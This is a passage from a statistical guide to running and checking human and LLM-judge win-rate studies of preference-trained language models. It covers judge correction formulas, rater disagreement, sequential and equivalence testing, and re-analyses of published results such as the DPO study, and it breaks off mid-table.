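At the best weight, the variance is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(h)}{n}\left[1 - r^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}\right]$$

With unlimited model judgments, the human sample is therefore as informative as one $1/(1-r^2)$ times its size. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better when the comparisons are a random sample and the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts.

If verdicts are balanced, $r$ is twice the match rate minus 1. A match rate of 70 percent gives $r$ = 0.4, so adding model judgments makes 272 human judgments as informative as about 324, and the smallest detectable difference falls from 8.5 to 7.8 points. The first 1,000 model judgments provide most of that gain, raising the equivalent number of human judgments to 311.

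A high match rate can also come with no gain. If people and the judge each choose the new model 90 percent of the time but independently of each other, they match on 82 percent of comparisons. The correlation is zero, so the judge's choices give no information about which comparisons people would decide differently.

Rater disagreement limits $r$ because no judge can predict the part of a verdict that depends on which rater gives it. With balanced verdicts, $r^2$ can't exceed $2A-1$, so the gain can't exceed $1/(2(1-A))$.

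| Agreement between raters | Gain with a judge as accurate as one rater | Largest possible gain | 272 judgments are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.10 times | 1.43 times | 299 to 389 |
| 70% | 1.19 times | 1.67 times | 324 to 453 |
| 75% | 1.33 times | 2.00 times | 363 to 544 |

The table's values are calculated from the two formulas and assume unlimited model judgments. A similar limit appears in translation. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, calculated that adding a perfect automatic metric to crowdworkers' scores of translations would give only the precision of 1.3 times as many scores. They list a gain of 4.33 for one set of professional ratings, but their formula gives about 2.1, since 53 percent of that set's variance is reducible.

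Most published gains fit these limits. Dorner and colleagues found that adding GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench would less than double the effective number of expert verdicts for every model tested, though it came close for some. They also report that earlier papers rarely achieved gains above 50 percent. Their best-known result, that a judge can at most double the effective number of human verdicts, assumes that the judge's match rate with people is no higher than the evaluated model's score. That assumption fails for a model with a 58 percent win rate and a judge that matches people 70 percent of the time, so for close comparisons the limit comes from rater disagreement instead.

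Kim's example looks much better. It replaces a study of 200 human ratings with 65 human ratings and 2,000 model ratings, which makes each human rating worth about three. The design uses an equivalent estimator, and its sample-size formula can be rearranged as

$$n = \frac{n^*(1-r^2)}{1 - r^2 n^*/N}$$

where $n^*$ is the number of human judgments the study would need without a judge, and $N$ here counts every item the judge rates. The example assumes that $r^2$ is 0.70. For balanced win-rate verdicts, this would require raters who agree with each other at least 85 percent of the time. If they agree 70 percent of the time, the formula gives 125 human judgments with a perfect judge and 171 with a judge as accurate as one rater. Kim treats human ratings as the gold standard and says that the method doesn't address inconsistent raters.

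Choosing which comparisons people see can further reduce the number of human labels needed. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) used the model's confidence to choose the items for human labeling, which gave 1,000 human labels an effective sample size of at least 1,250. A simpler mix of human and model labels that ignored confidence sometimes did worse than human labels alone. Kim calculates that assigning more human reviews to the kinds of item where the judge predicts human judgments poorly saves up to 12.9 percent of reviews when $r^2$ is 0.8 for one kind and 0.1 for another, but barely 2 percent when the values are 0.6 and 0.3. Rater disagreement keeps $r^2$ below about 0.5 in most win-rate studies, so the smaller saving is probably more realistic.

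Using the judge's probabilities may help more than using only its yes-or-no answers. Take the earlier case of 70 percent agreement, in which people are unanimous on 40 percent of comparisons and evenly divided on the rest. The best yes-or-no judge gives a gain of 1.19, but a judge that answers "50 percent" on the divided comparisons reaches the full 1.67 (arithmetic). Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested probabilities on social-science texts, not win rates, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B. After correction with human labels, using probabilities cut the error of their regression estimates by 3.4 to 20.8 percent compared with using each model's top label. On two of the three datasets, plain correction with top labels was less accurate than human labels alone for all three models.

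*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends dropping the judge if $r^2$ is below 0.2. A judge that agrees with people 70 percent of the time has an $r^2$ of 0.16, so GPT-4 in the DPO study would fall below that cutoff. Kim argues that even a modest $r^2$ saves some human reviews. Both are right about the arithmetic. An $r^2$ below 0.2 gives a gain of less than 25 percent, which may or may not be worth the trouble of setting up a judge.

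The gain is smaller still when a few people make all the judgments, because a model judge reduces the uncertainty from the choice of prompts but not from the choice of raters. With 12 raters who make 25 judgments each and a rater correlation of 0.05, the variance inflation is 2.2, and a judge with an $r^2$ of 0.16 lowers it to 2.04. The 300 judgments are then equivalent to 147 independent ones instead of 136, a gain of 8 percent, compared with 19 percent if the judgments were independent.

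### When the human sample fails to correct the judge

A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of how well a model judge matches people. If 30 human judgments give a correlation of 0.4 with the judge, the 95 percent interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.05 to 0.66. The judge might add almost nothing, or it might make the human sample as informative as one 1.8 times as large. Kim warns that a pilot that overestimates the squared correlation, $r^2$, leads to too few human reviews. Suppose the judge matches people 75 percent of the time in the pilot but only 70 percent in general. A study planned to be as precise as 300 human judgments, using 3,000 model judgments, would collect 231 human judgments but be only as precise as about 271.

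Developers often try several judge prompts and keep the one that best matches the human verdicts. If they then use the same verdicts to measure the judge's bias, the bias looks smaller than it is. If the chosen prompt's win rate exactly equals the human one on those comparisons, the plain correction is zero, and the estimate is just the judge's own win rate on the large set, bias included. Rafailov and colleagues chose their concise prompt partly by comparing it with the volunteers' verdicts, so those verdicts couldn't also have provided a fair correction. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* advises tuning the judge on separate data.

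The plain correction can fail when the prompts people label differ from those in the large set. Suppose a judge picks the human-preferred answer 70 percent of the time, whichever model wrote it. Researchers ask people about a curated set on which the models are tied. The judge also picks the new model 50 percent of the time there, so the correction is zero. On the large set, people would prefer the new model 65 percent of the time, but the judge picks it only 0.65 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 56 percent of the time, and the correction leaves that estimate unchanged.

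Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose a different correction for this situation. They use the human labels to estimate $q_1$, the judge's accuracy when the true answer is a win, and $q_0$, its accuracy when the true answer is a loss. If the judge reports a win rate of $\hat{p}$, the corrected rate is

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

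In the example, this gives (0.56 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.4 = 65 percent, which is correct. The method works if the judge's error rates are the same in both sets, but dividing by 0.4 also magnifies every error in the estimates of $q_0$ and $q_1$. With balanced verdicts and unlimited model judgments, it makes the human sample as informative as one $r^2/(1-r^2)$ times its size (arithmetic), so it beats human judgments alone only if $r^2$ exceeds 0.5. No judge that Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for their method to do so. When the rate $A$ at which raters agree with each other is below 75 percent, no judge can be accurate enough, because $r^2$ can't exceed $2A-1$.

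Drawing the human comparisons at random from the large set is a cheaper remedy. The weighted estimate then stays valid even if the judge is bad, because the researcher controls which comparisons people see. If raters skip long answers, the sample is no longer random, so the study should record every skip.

A correction for a judge's bias on one model can be wrong for another. When GPT-4 judged with the concise prompt, DPO's win rate was 4 points lower than when the volunteers judged, and the SFT model's was 11 points lower. Correcting the DPO result with the SFT figure would have added 7 points too many. Dorner and colleagues say that researchers have to estimate the bias again for each model. The same applies to each new judge prompt or version.

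### Why early checks create false positives

Early stopping saves judgments when the difference between models is large. However, testing the results every so often and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 produces too many false positives. Each test is another opportunity for a chance difference to reach significance, and a study that stops there never collects the judgments that might have reversed the result. If two models are equally good, testing at the 5 percent level after 100, 200 and 300 judgments finds a significant difference about 11 percent of the time. The rate is about 14 percent with five equally spaced tests and about 25 percent with twenty (calculated from the normal approximation).

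Interim testing prevents this by fixing the number of tests in advance and using a stricter threshold for each. Wei and colleagues used the Pocock correction, which requires a p-value below 0.0221 at each of three tests and keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5 percent. In a study of 300 judgments, the researcher stops early if either model wins at least 62 of the first 100 or 117 of the first 200. Otherwise, the final test requires 171 wins out of 300, compared with 168 in a study with only one test.

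The next table compares the two plans, calculated from the binomial distribution and its normal approximation.

| True win rate | Power, one test | Judgments | Power, three tests | Average judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 78% | 300 | 70% | 226 |
| 65% | over 99% | 300 | over 99% | 125 |

If the models are equally good, the three-test plan uses about 295 judgments on average, saving almost none. At a 58 percent win rate, it saves about a quarter of the judgments but lowers power by 8 points to 70 percent, which a single-test study could reach with only about 250 judgments. The plan saves many judgments only when the difference between the models is large.

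A futility rule saves judgments when the difference between two models is small. Wei and colleagues stop a comparison if the p-value at an interim test is above 0.5, which after 100 judgments means between 47 and 53 wins. At that point, the rule would stop a comparison of two equally good models about half the time. It would also stop about 17 percent of comparisons in which one model's true win rate is 58 percent, so it is a poor choice for a team that needs to detect an 8-point margin.

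### Savings in machine translation

Wei and colleagues tested these rules on 4,004 comparisons between pairs of translation systems, collected over two years at Microsoft. Each pair of systems had about 1,200 human judgments, given as scores from 0 to 100 rather than choices between two outputs. For nine of the ten most common language pairs, the median difference between systems was smaller than the evaluations could reliably detect. Wei and colleagues therefore looked for better ways to use the budget, because they expected automatic metrics to provide a gain of only about 1.2 times.

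The researchers simulated new studies by resampling the existing scores 1,000 times per pair. Interim testing with the futility rule needed 990 judgments per pair to match the average power of a single test with 1,200, or 18 percent fewer. At three times the number of judgments, the reduction was 27 or 28 percent (the paper gives both figures). The method gained power on pairs with moderate and large differences but lost some power on pairs with small differences.

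These savings depend on having many comparisons to run. Most of the Microsoft pairs were either nearly tied or far apart, so the judgments saved on them could go to the borderline pairs. A team running a single study of a new training method can't move judgments between pairs, so it should expect savings closer to those in the table above.

Small studies also need to schedule their tests by the number of raters who have finished. If the first 100 judgments come from four people, an early win may reflect only their preferences. A study with 30 raters could test after 10, 20 and 30 have finished, using an analysis that accounts for differences between raters. The raters would need to be recruited in stages, because stopping early saves nothing if they all work on the same afternoon.

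Early stopping also exaggerates the margin, just as significant results from small studies do. Readers therefore need to know that the study stopped early and which stopping rule it used.

### Testing after every judgment

Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues didn't fix the number of tests in their 2021 simulations of dynamic evaluation, the ones that found one rater per comparison to be cheapest. Their rule updates the result as judgments arrive and declares a winner when the observed win rate exceeds one half by more than

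$$t = \sqrt{\frac{-\ln \delta}{2n}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error, which they set at 0.001. This comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to fall from its true value. With 300 judgments, a model has to win more than 60.7 percent to be declared better, compared with about 56 percent in an ordinary test.

The inequality holds for a number of judgments chosen in advance, so checking it repeatedly raises the chance of error above 0.001. Because the threshold is strict, the chance stays low. For two equal models checked after every one of 3,500 judgments, the chance of ever declaring a winner is roughly 1 percent or less, by a normal approximation. The strict threshold also requires a larger study. The easiest simulated comparison, with a margin of about 11 points, took 338 judgments on average, while a study of fixed size would need about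 155 for 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent level.

Newer methods give an exact guarantee on the false positive rate however often the researcher looks at the results. One family uses e-processes, which work like a series of bets against the claim that the models are equal. The researcher starts with 1 unit and, before each verdict, bets a share $f$ of the current holding on the new model. The holding is multiplied by $1+f$ after a win and by $1-f$ after a loss. If the models are equal, the bets are fair, and the chance that the holding ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore check after every verdict and stop at 20 units. To test for a difference in either direction, the researcher adds a second set of bets on the old model and raises the target to 40 units for each set.

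The best bet is twice the true margin, so $f$ is 0.16 for a true win rate of 58 percent. The holding then reaches 40 after about 290 judgments on average (3.69 / 0.01285, the logarithm of 40 divided by the average growth per judgment), close to the 307 a fixed study needs for 80 percent power. If the true win rate is only 54 percent, the same bet has an average growth of about zero, so the study could run for a very long time without an answer. Researchers therefore need a reasonable guess at the margin here too, or a method that adjusts the bets as verdicts arrive.

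Recent work on AI evaluation uses sequential methods in larger settings. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) covers audits of AI systems that carry out tasks, with conclusions that hold no matter when the audit stops. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) combines model and human verdicts to rank many models. Its intervals remain valid when earlier votes determine which pair of models people see next, even if the assumed preference model is wrong. A study of two models has only one pair, but a team comparing five versions of a model could use this method to collect more human judgments on the close pairs.

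## Analysing the results and checking published claims

Researchers interpreting their own results and readers checking a published claim can do much of the analysis with the earlier formulas and a few numbers that most papers print. The DPO study is good practice because Rafailov and colleagues published nearly all the numbers needed.

### The 58 percent, step by step

The volunteers preferred DPO to PPO in 58 percent of 272 judgments. If the judgments were independent, the standard error would be √(0.58 × 0.42 / 272) = 0.030, and the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 52.1 to 63.9 percent. An ordinary test against 50 percent gives a p-value of about 0.008.

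Two people judged most of the comparisons, so the judgments were not independent. With two judgments on 125 comparisons and one on 25, the average judgment shares its comparison with 0.91 others (250/275). The volunteers agreed 65 percent of the time, which implies a correlation of 0.28 between judgments of the same comparison. This multiplies the variance by 1 + 0.91 × 0.28 = 1.25 and widens the interval to 51.4 to 64.6 percent.

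The next step needs the number of raters in each match-up, which has to be inferred. Each volunteer made 25 judgments, and the three match-ups needed 300, 125 and 200. These would take exactly 12, 5 and 8 people, which adds up to the 25 volunteers and suggests that each person judged only one match-up. One volunteer didn't respond for the DPO match-up, so its 275 judgments probably came from 11 people. The survey screenshot in Rafailov and colleagues' appendix also suggests that each survey covered one match-up, since its identifier decodes to a string beginning "dpo_temp0", followed by "group 5".

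If 11 people made 25 judgments each, a rater correlation of 0.02 adds 24 × 0.02 = 0.48 to the variance inflation, and the lower end of the interval falls to 50.3 percent. At a correlation of 0.025, it falls to 50 percent. The volunteers' personal win rates would then typically differ from the average by about 8 points, which is plausible. Rafailov and colleagues didn't publish results for individual volunteers, so readers can't check whether they varied this much.

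| Assumption | Variance inflation | Effective sample size | 95% interval for the win rate | Mean reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judgments | 1.00 | 272 | 52.1 to 63.9% | 0.12 to 0.78 |
| Shared comparisons | 1.25 | 217 | 51.4 to 64.6% | 0.08 to 0.82 |
| Shared comparisons, rater correlation 0.02 | 1.73 | 157 | 50.3 to 65.7% | 0.02 to 0.89 |
| Shared comparisons, rater correlation 0.05 | 2.45 | 111 | 48.8 to 67.2% | −0.07 to 0.98 |

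The last column gives the log-odds of each end of the interval, multiplied by 1.37, the earlier correction for gaps that vary between prompts. All rows use the normal distribution's threshold of 1.96 standard errors. With 11 raters, a t-test would use 2.23, and at that threshold a rater correlation of only 0.008 would bring the lower end of the interval to 50 percent.

The data support the claim that DPO's summaries were at least about as good as PPO's. The claim that they were better holds for these volunteers, but extends to similar readers only if the volunteers' tastes were much alike.

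The same check casts doubt on PPO's apparent advantage over the SFT model. The SFT model won 43 percent of its 122 judgments against PPO, with an interval of 34 to 52 percent even assuming the judgments were independent. Because that interval includes 50 percent, the human data don't establish that PPO improved on supervised fine-tuning.

### Does GPT-4 agree with people as often as people agree with each other?

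Rafailov and colleagues justified using GPT-4 as a judge by noting that it matched the volunteers on 67 to 70 percent of the DPO judgments, while the volunteers matched each other on 65 percent. The 65 percent is too uncertain to show which rate is higher. Treating the two rates as independent, GPT-4's rate with the concise prompt (67 percent) could be from about 8 points below the volunteers' rate to 12 points above it. The 65 percent is also a low benchmark, since a perfect judge would match the volunteers about 77 percent of the time.

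A judge with a high agreement rate can still misstate a win rate if most of its errors favor one model. The published percentages are enough to check GPT-4 for this. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 disagreed with the volunteers on 30 percent of the DPO judgments, and its win rate for DPO was 11 points lower than theirs. The cases where only the volunteers preferred DPO and the cases where only GPT-4 did must therefore add up to 30 percent and differ by 11 points, which makes them 20.5 and 9.5 percent.

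| Match-up and GPT-4 prompt | Volunteer chose the new model, GPT-4 chose PPO | Volunteer chose PPO, GPT-4 chose the new model | GPT-4's win rate minus the volunteers' (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, simple | 20.5% | 9.5% | −11 points (−17 to −5) |
| DPO, concise | 18.5% | 14.5% | −4 points (−11 to +3) |
| SFT, simple | 19.5% | 3.5% | −16 points (−24 to −8) |
| SFT, concise | 16% | 5% | −11 points (−19 to −3) |

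These figures assume that GPT-4's win rates cover the same judgments as the volunteers', and the intervals ignore correlation between judgments. GPT-4 favoured PPO more than the volunteers did in every row. Greater accuracy can't explain this in the DPO rows, because a judge that made fewer errors than the volunteers should have given DPO more than 58 percent. With the concise prompt, the data are still consistent with a bias of 11 points, which is larger than the 8-point margin the judge had to measure.

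The two prompts gave DPO win rates of 47 and 54 percent, but neither can be distinguished from 50 percent, because with about 150 comparisons each figure has a confidence interval of about 8 points either way.

Researchers have since proposed formal tests of whether a model judge can replace human annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out one annotator at a time and estimates how often the model represents the remaining annotators better than the omitted person does, and vice versa. The model gets a small allowance for being cheaper. Researchers may use the model if it beats at least half of the annotators in these comparisons, after a correction for the number of tests.

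The procedure works best when several people judge the same items, but few win-rate studies are set up that way. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts it to annotators who share no items by comparing agreement within an all-human panel with agreement in a panel that includes the model. In a check on data with known answers, it passed 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. However, the people in that check were right 94 percent of the time, so its conditions were far from those of a preference study.

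*AltRA-Test* also warns that a judge with no information can pass the test when people agree very little. It recommends using the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2, presumably on a chance-corrected scale. The DPO volunteers' agreement is about 0.3 on that scale, but its interval extends down to 0.14.

Some recent studies fall well below the cutoff. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), three team leads blindly compared a fine-tuned model with the same model after additional DPO training, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.036. The paper argues that people can disagree about individual prompts and still have similar preferences overall. That is correct for the win rate. If each rater independently has a 60 percent chance of choosing the new model on every prompt, kappa is zero when verdicts are recorded by model, and the win rate is still 60 percent. But such data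 can't validate a judge, because nobody can predict individual verdicts this close to random.

The original argument is still in use. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behavior in AI systems, had six people label whether responses broke a rule. It found that its model judge matched people 86.7 percent of the time, while people matched each other 88.9 percent of the time, and concluded that the two were about equally consistent. The human figure comes from 90 pairs of labels, so the judge's true rate could be anywhere from about 10 points below the human rate to 6 points above it. If people match each other 88.9 percent of the time, a perfect judge would match about 94 percent of their labels.

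The gap in quality between outputs affects how often model judges agree with people, as well as how often people agree with each other. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that agreement, both among experts and between experts and a model judge, was much higher for three clearly different systems than for a set of six with several of similar quality. Researchers should test a judge on the systems they want to compare, because almost any judge will look good when the differences in quality are large.

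### When "no significant difference" becomes "equally good"

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model instead of people to label training comparisons. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) tested whether this lowers quality. Human raters preferred RLAIF to RLHF 50 percent of the time on summaries and 52 percent on helpful dialogue. The researchers called the two "equally preferred", explaining that the win rate was not significantly different from 50 percent.

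Whether that is fair depends on the number of judgments per match-up, which the appendix doesn't give. It gives only a total of about 2,000 rating instances, with three raters for each. The number can be estimated from a footnote, which reports a p-value of 0.07 for the difference between another pair of win rates on summaries, 71 and 68 percent against the same opponent. If the researchers treated the judgments as independent, that p-value implies about 1,500 judgments per match-up, though it could be anywhere from 900 to 3,500 because the win rates are rounded.

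With three raters per post, 1,500 judgments might be worth about 750 independent ones. The 95 percent interval for summaries would then be roughly 46 to 54 percent. The study was large enough to exclude big differences, so its conclusion was close to right, but the lack of significance didn't establish it. The same researchers also had people rank 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and again found no significant difference. Seventy comparisons can detect only margins of about 17 points or more, and in that case the researchers sensibly asked for a more systematic analysis.

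Two later descriptions of RLAIF's performance omit how large a difference the raters could have missed. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as "comparable to or even superior to RLHF, as evaluated by human raters". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, says results suggest RLAIF can match RLHF on summarization and dialogue.

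### Testing for equivalence

A different kind of test can support a claim that two models are equally good. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), on models shrunk to reduce running costs, distinguishes certification, which means showing that a difference is smaller than a margin declared in advance, from failing to detect a difference.

The standard method for showing equivalence is a pair of one-sided tests (TOST). Suppose a researcher decides that a win rate between 45 and 55 percent makes no practical difference. One test must reject a true win rate of 55 percent or more, and the other must reject 45 percent or less, each at the 5 percent level. This is the same as checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between 45 and 55 percent.

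The sample size follows from the same reasoning as before. The 90 percent interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way. If the models are truly tied, the observed win rate falls within 1.28 standard errors of one half 80 percent of the time. The declared margin $d$ has to cover both distances, so

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.28)^2}{4d^2}$$

Showing that two models are equivalent to within 5 points takes about 860 independent judgments, compared with 785 to detect a 5-point difference. Showing equivalence to within 3 points takes about 2,380. A study with 300 judgments can show equivalence only to within about 8.5 points. These equivalence figures assume an exact tie. If the true win rate is 52 percent, 860 judgments give only about 54 percent power to show equivalence to within 5 points.

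Under the assumptions above, RLAIF passes this test on summaries, with a 90 percent interval of 47 to 53 percent. This result is less secure after the researchers adjust for length, because their model predicts a 47 percent win rate for summaries of equal length, which would put the lower end near 44 percent. On dialogue, the upper end of the unadjusted interval is almost exactly 55 percent.

An equivalence result is only as strict as its margin. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text, made answers worse. Three annotators judged each of 6,000 pairs in five languages and could choose either answer, "both good" or "both bad". Majority votes favored the watermarked answer on 643 pairs and the ordinary one on 620, and the rest counted as ties. The paper set a margin of 5 percentage points for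 wins minus losses, divided by all pairs, including ties. The overall result and four of the languages passed, but Arabic narrowly missed.

Because 79 percent of the pairs were ties, this margin is wider than it looks. Overall, one version could win 62 percent of the pairs that had a winner and still be within 5 points. The limit also varies by language (arithmetic from the published counts):

| Language | Pairs | Pairs with a winner | Highest win rate within the margin | Observed win rate, watermarked | Result |
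|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,000 | 270 | 69% | 46% | Equivalent |
| Chinese | 1,000 | 158 | 66% | 53% | Equivalent |
| Hindi | 1,000 | 180 | 64% | 51% | Equivalent |
| Japanese | 1,000 | 273 | 59% | 52% | Equivalent |
| Arabic | 1,000 | 382 | 57% | 53% | Missed |

Arabic faced the strictest limit because its annotators chose a winner most often. Sander and colleagues argue that ties are direct evidence that people can't tell the answers apart. That is reasonable for a watermark, which is meant to go unnoticed. Their overall result would also hold with a margin of 5 points on the win rate itself, since the 90 percent interval for the 1,263 pairs with a winner is about 49 to 53 percent. No individual language would pass that stricter test.

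Unlike ordinary tests, equivalence tests have the further weakness that careless raters make the researcher's desired result more likely. Three annotators choosing at random among the four options would produce no real preference and many ties, and they would pass the *TextSeal* test about 76 percent of the time with 1,000 pairs and 98 percent of the time with 2,000. The real annotators did better than chance, agreeing on 37 percent of Japanese pairs and 67 percent of English ones, compared with 25 percent for random choice. Still, a claim of equivalence needs control comparisons with a known answer to show that the raters would have noticed a difference.

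A result can also support both equivalence and a probable difference. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared listeners' ratings of a small model trained with reinforcement learning and of a baseline, GPT-4o mini, using an equivalence margin of 0.25 on a five-point scale. The 90 percent interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, which is entirely within the margin but excludes zero. The best reading is that a small difference probably exists, but that the researchers had decided beforehand to treat a difference of that size as unimportant.

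### Why significant results overstate the margin

Low power also inflates the margins that reach significance. At a true win rate of 53 percent, a study with 200 independent judgments finds a significant win about 14 percent of the time. The observed win rates in those cases are all 57 percent or more and average about 58.6 percent, so the average margin over 50 percent is nearly three times the true one.

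Readers see these results more often than the other 86 percent because researchers are more likely to write up a win. Readers can judge a published margin by finding an estimate from other data and asking what the study would have reported if that estimate were correct.

In the DPO paper's main results, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61 percent of the time and PPO's 57 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of these rates differ by 0.17, which predicts that DPO should beat PPO about 54 percent of the time. If the true rate were 54 percent, a study with 272 independent judgments would find a significant difference about 26 percent of the time, and significant wins for DPO would average about 58 percent, the same rate the paper's volunteers produced.

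This doesn't prove the true rate was 54 percent. GPT-4 leaned towards PPO in the other comparisons, so its estimate may be too low, and the sampling temperatures differed slightly. But the human result fits a true margin of 4 points about as well as one of 8, and a team planning to repeat the study should plan for the smaller margin. At 4 points, 80 percent power requires about 1,230 independent judgments, compared with 307 at 8 points.

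### Finding where optimization starts to do harm

More optimization doesn't always produce a better model. The standard early evidence comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* in 2020. The researchers optimized models against a learned reward by different amounts and had people compare the summaries with human-written ones. Human preference for the models' summaries rose at first and then fell, while the reward model continued to predict improvement. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the same pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, which let them measure the true score at many levels of optimization without paying anyone.

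Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell slightly late in training, and asked whether this was reward over-optimization. *SIPO* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer decline in image generators, where a version of DPO can get worse over long training runs, with the training reward rising while the evaluation score falls. Yang, Yang and colleagues tracked this with automatic scores because they needed measurements throughout training.

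A small human study can't trace such a curve. Suppose people compare each of two checkpoints (saved versions of the model from different stages of training) with the same baseline 100 times. The standard error of the difference between the two win rates is √(2 × 0.25 / 100) = 7.1 points, and 80 percent power requires a difference of 2.8 standard errors, or about 20 points. If the first checkpoint wins 60 percent of its comparisons, the second would have to win only about 40 percent, losing to the baseline more often than it wins, before the study could reliably detect the decline.

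The peak is just as hard to locate. If five checkpoints have true win rates of 54, 58, 60, 58 and 54 percent against the starting model, and each gets 100 comparisons, the best checkpoint has the highest observed win rate only about 40 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. With 1,000 comparisons each, or 5,000 in total, this rises to about 70 percent (normal approximation).

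Testing two checkpoints directly against each other takes far fewer comparisons than testing each against a baseline. Detecting a fall in win rate from 60 to 55 percent against the baseline takes about 1,570 comparisons per checkpoint, or 3,140 in total. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the earlier checkpoint should beat the later one about 55 percent of the time, and detecting that difference takes only about 750 comparisons.

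Developers therefore usually choose checkpoints by automatic scores, which limits what the human study can show. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* picked four checkpoints with high reward on validation prompts, asked a language model to compare them with the SFT model, and inspected a dozen examples by hand. Of these four, human raters saw outputs from only the chosen one. Their ratings can show that it beat the SFT model, but not whether training had already passed its best point.

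### Several match-ups

Most studies test more than one pair of models. If a researcher runs ten independent tests on equally good pairs at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40 percent. Choosing the best result also inflates the win rate. If five new versions are all exactly as good as the baseline and each gets 200 judgments, the highest of their five win rates will be about 54 percent on average.

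Holm's method is a simple correction for multiple tests. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. In the DPO study's three match-ups, the p-values are near zero for high-temperature PPO, about 0.018 for DPO after allowing for shared comparisons, and about 0.12 for SFT. The thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so high-temperature PPO and DPO pass and SFT doesn't.

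No such correction is needed when the claim is that every test passes. A developer who says that a model is equivalent to its predecessor in all five languages must pass all five tests, which is already harder than passing one.

Correcting for the number of tests doesn't account for having few raters. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own benchmark, in which eight language models summarized the emotion of a sentence in emojis. Three Bangla speakers had rated every output for 290 sentences on a 1-to-5 scale, giving 6,960 ratings. Tests that treated the sentences as the sample found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models, or 13 after Holm's correction, while tests that treated the three raters as the sample found none.

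The raters' disagreements about the models were larger than the differences between the models. Leaving out one rater changed the top model in two of three cases, and Claude-3-Haiku came first with one pair of raters and last with another. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters with the same 290 sentences, and that with three raters no number of sentences would be enough. They also found that models that used more emojis scored higher. When they compared only outputs of equal length, Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from sixth place to first.

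Emoji ratings are an extreme case, with almost no agreement between raters (alpha = 0.014). Side-by-side comparisons of full answers should be less affected, but any study with three raters could have the same problem, and most researchers don't publish the per-rater results that would reveal it.

### Small studies since 2025

Recent papers on preference optimization contain many small human studies, and some of their claims fail simple checks.

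*MaPPO* (2025) adds prior knowledge to DPO. Five people judged each pair of answers, and the method won a prompt if at least three preferred it. It won 59.4 percent of prompts, with an interval of about 3 points either way. The standard error implies a sample of about 1,000, which could be 1,000 prompts or five judgments on each of 200 prompts. In the second case, the interval for the 200 majority votes would be about 7 points either way. A majority vote also magnifies the margin. If each person had a 55 percent chance of preferring the method on every prompt, it would win 59.3 percent of five-person votes. In a separate test judged by GPT-4.1, the method won 52.86 percent with a standard error of 1.74. *MaPPO* reports that this result "still consistently favors" the new method, but the interval runs from 49 to 56 percent, which includes 50 percent.

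*TUR-DPO* (2026) changes how DPO weights its training examples. Two raters judged 200 dialogue items and 200 summarization items, with a procedure for settling disagreements. Against a common opponent, the new method's win rate was 2.5 points higher than DPO's in dialogue and 3.6 points higher in summarization. The paper reports p-values of 0.018 and 0.004 for differences in win rate on these tasks, but they can't come from the 200 human verdicts on each task. A lead of 2.5 points on 200 items is five items, and even if the two methods had identical results on all the others, the exact p-value would be 0.06. A lead of 3.6 points is about seven items, and the same calculation gives 0.016. The reported values probably come from a larger set of model judgments, so the human study doesn't confirm the improvement over DPO.

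*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) collected 107 human choices among four models, so each would win 25 percent by chance. The new method won 39.1 percent, plus or minus 9.2 points, and the researchers conclude that it is statistically distinct from the baselines. The interval excludes 25 percent, but the method differs significantly from the runner-up only if the runner-up won no more than about 24 percent of the choices.

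*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) presents its human evaluation only as a supporting check. Three non-expert colleagues compared 150 pairs of model responses, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after.

The table adds *Command A*, whose developers used about 65 annotators for each evaluation of 800 samples, as a contrast.

| Study | Raters | Verdicts | Agreement | Result and 95% interval | Smallest detectable difference |
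|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO study (2023) | 11 (inferred) | 272 on 150 comparisons | 65% | 58% (51 to 65) | 9.5 points |
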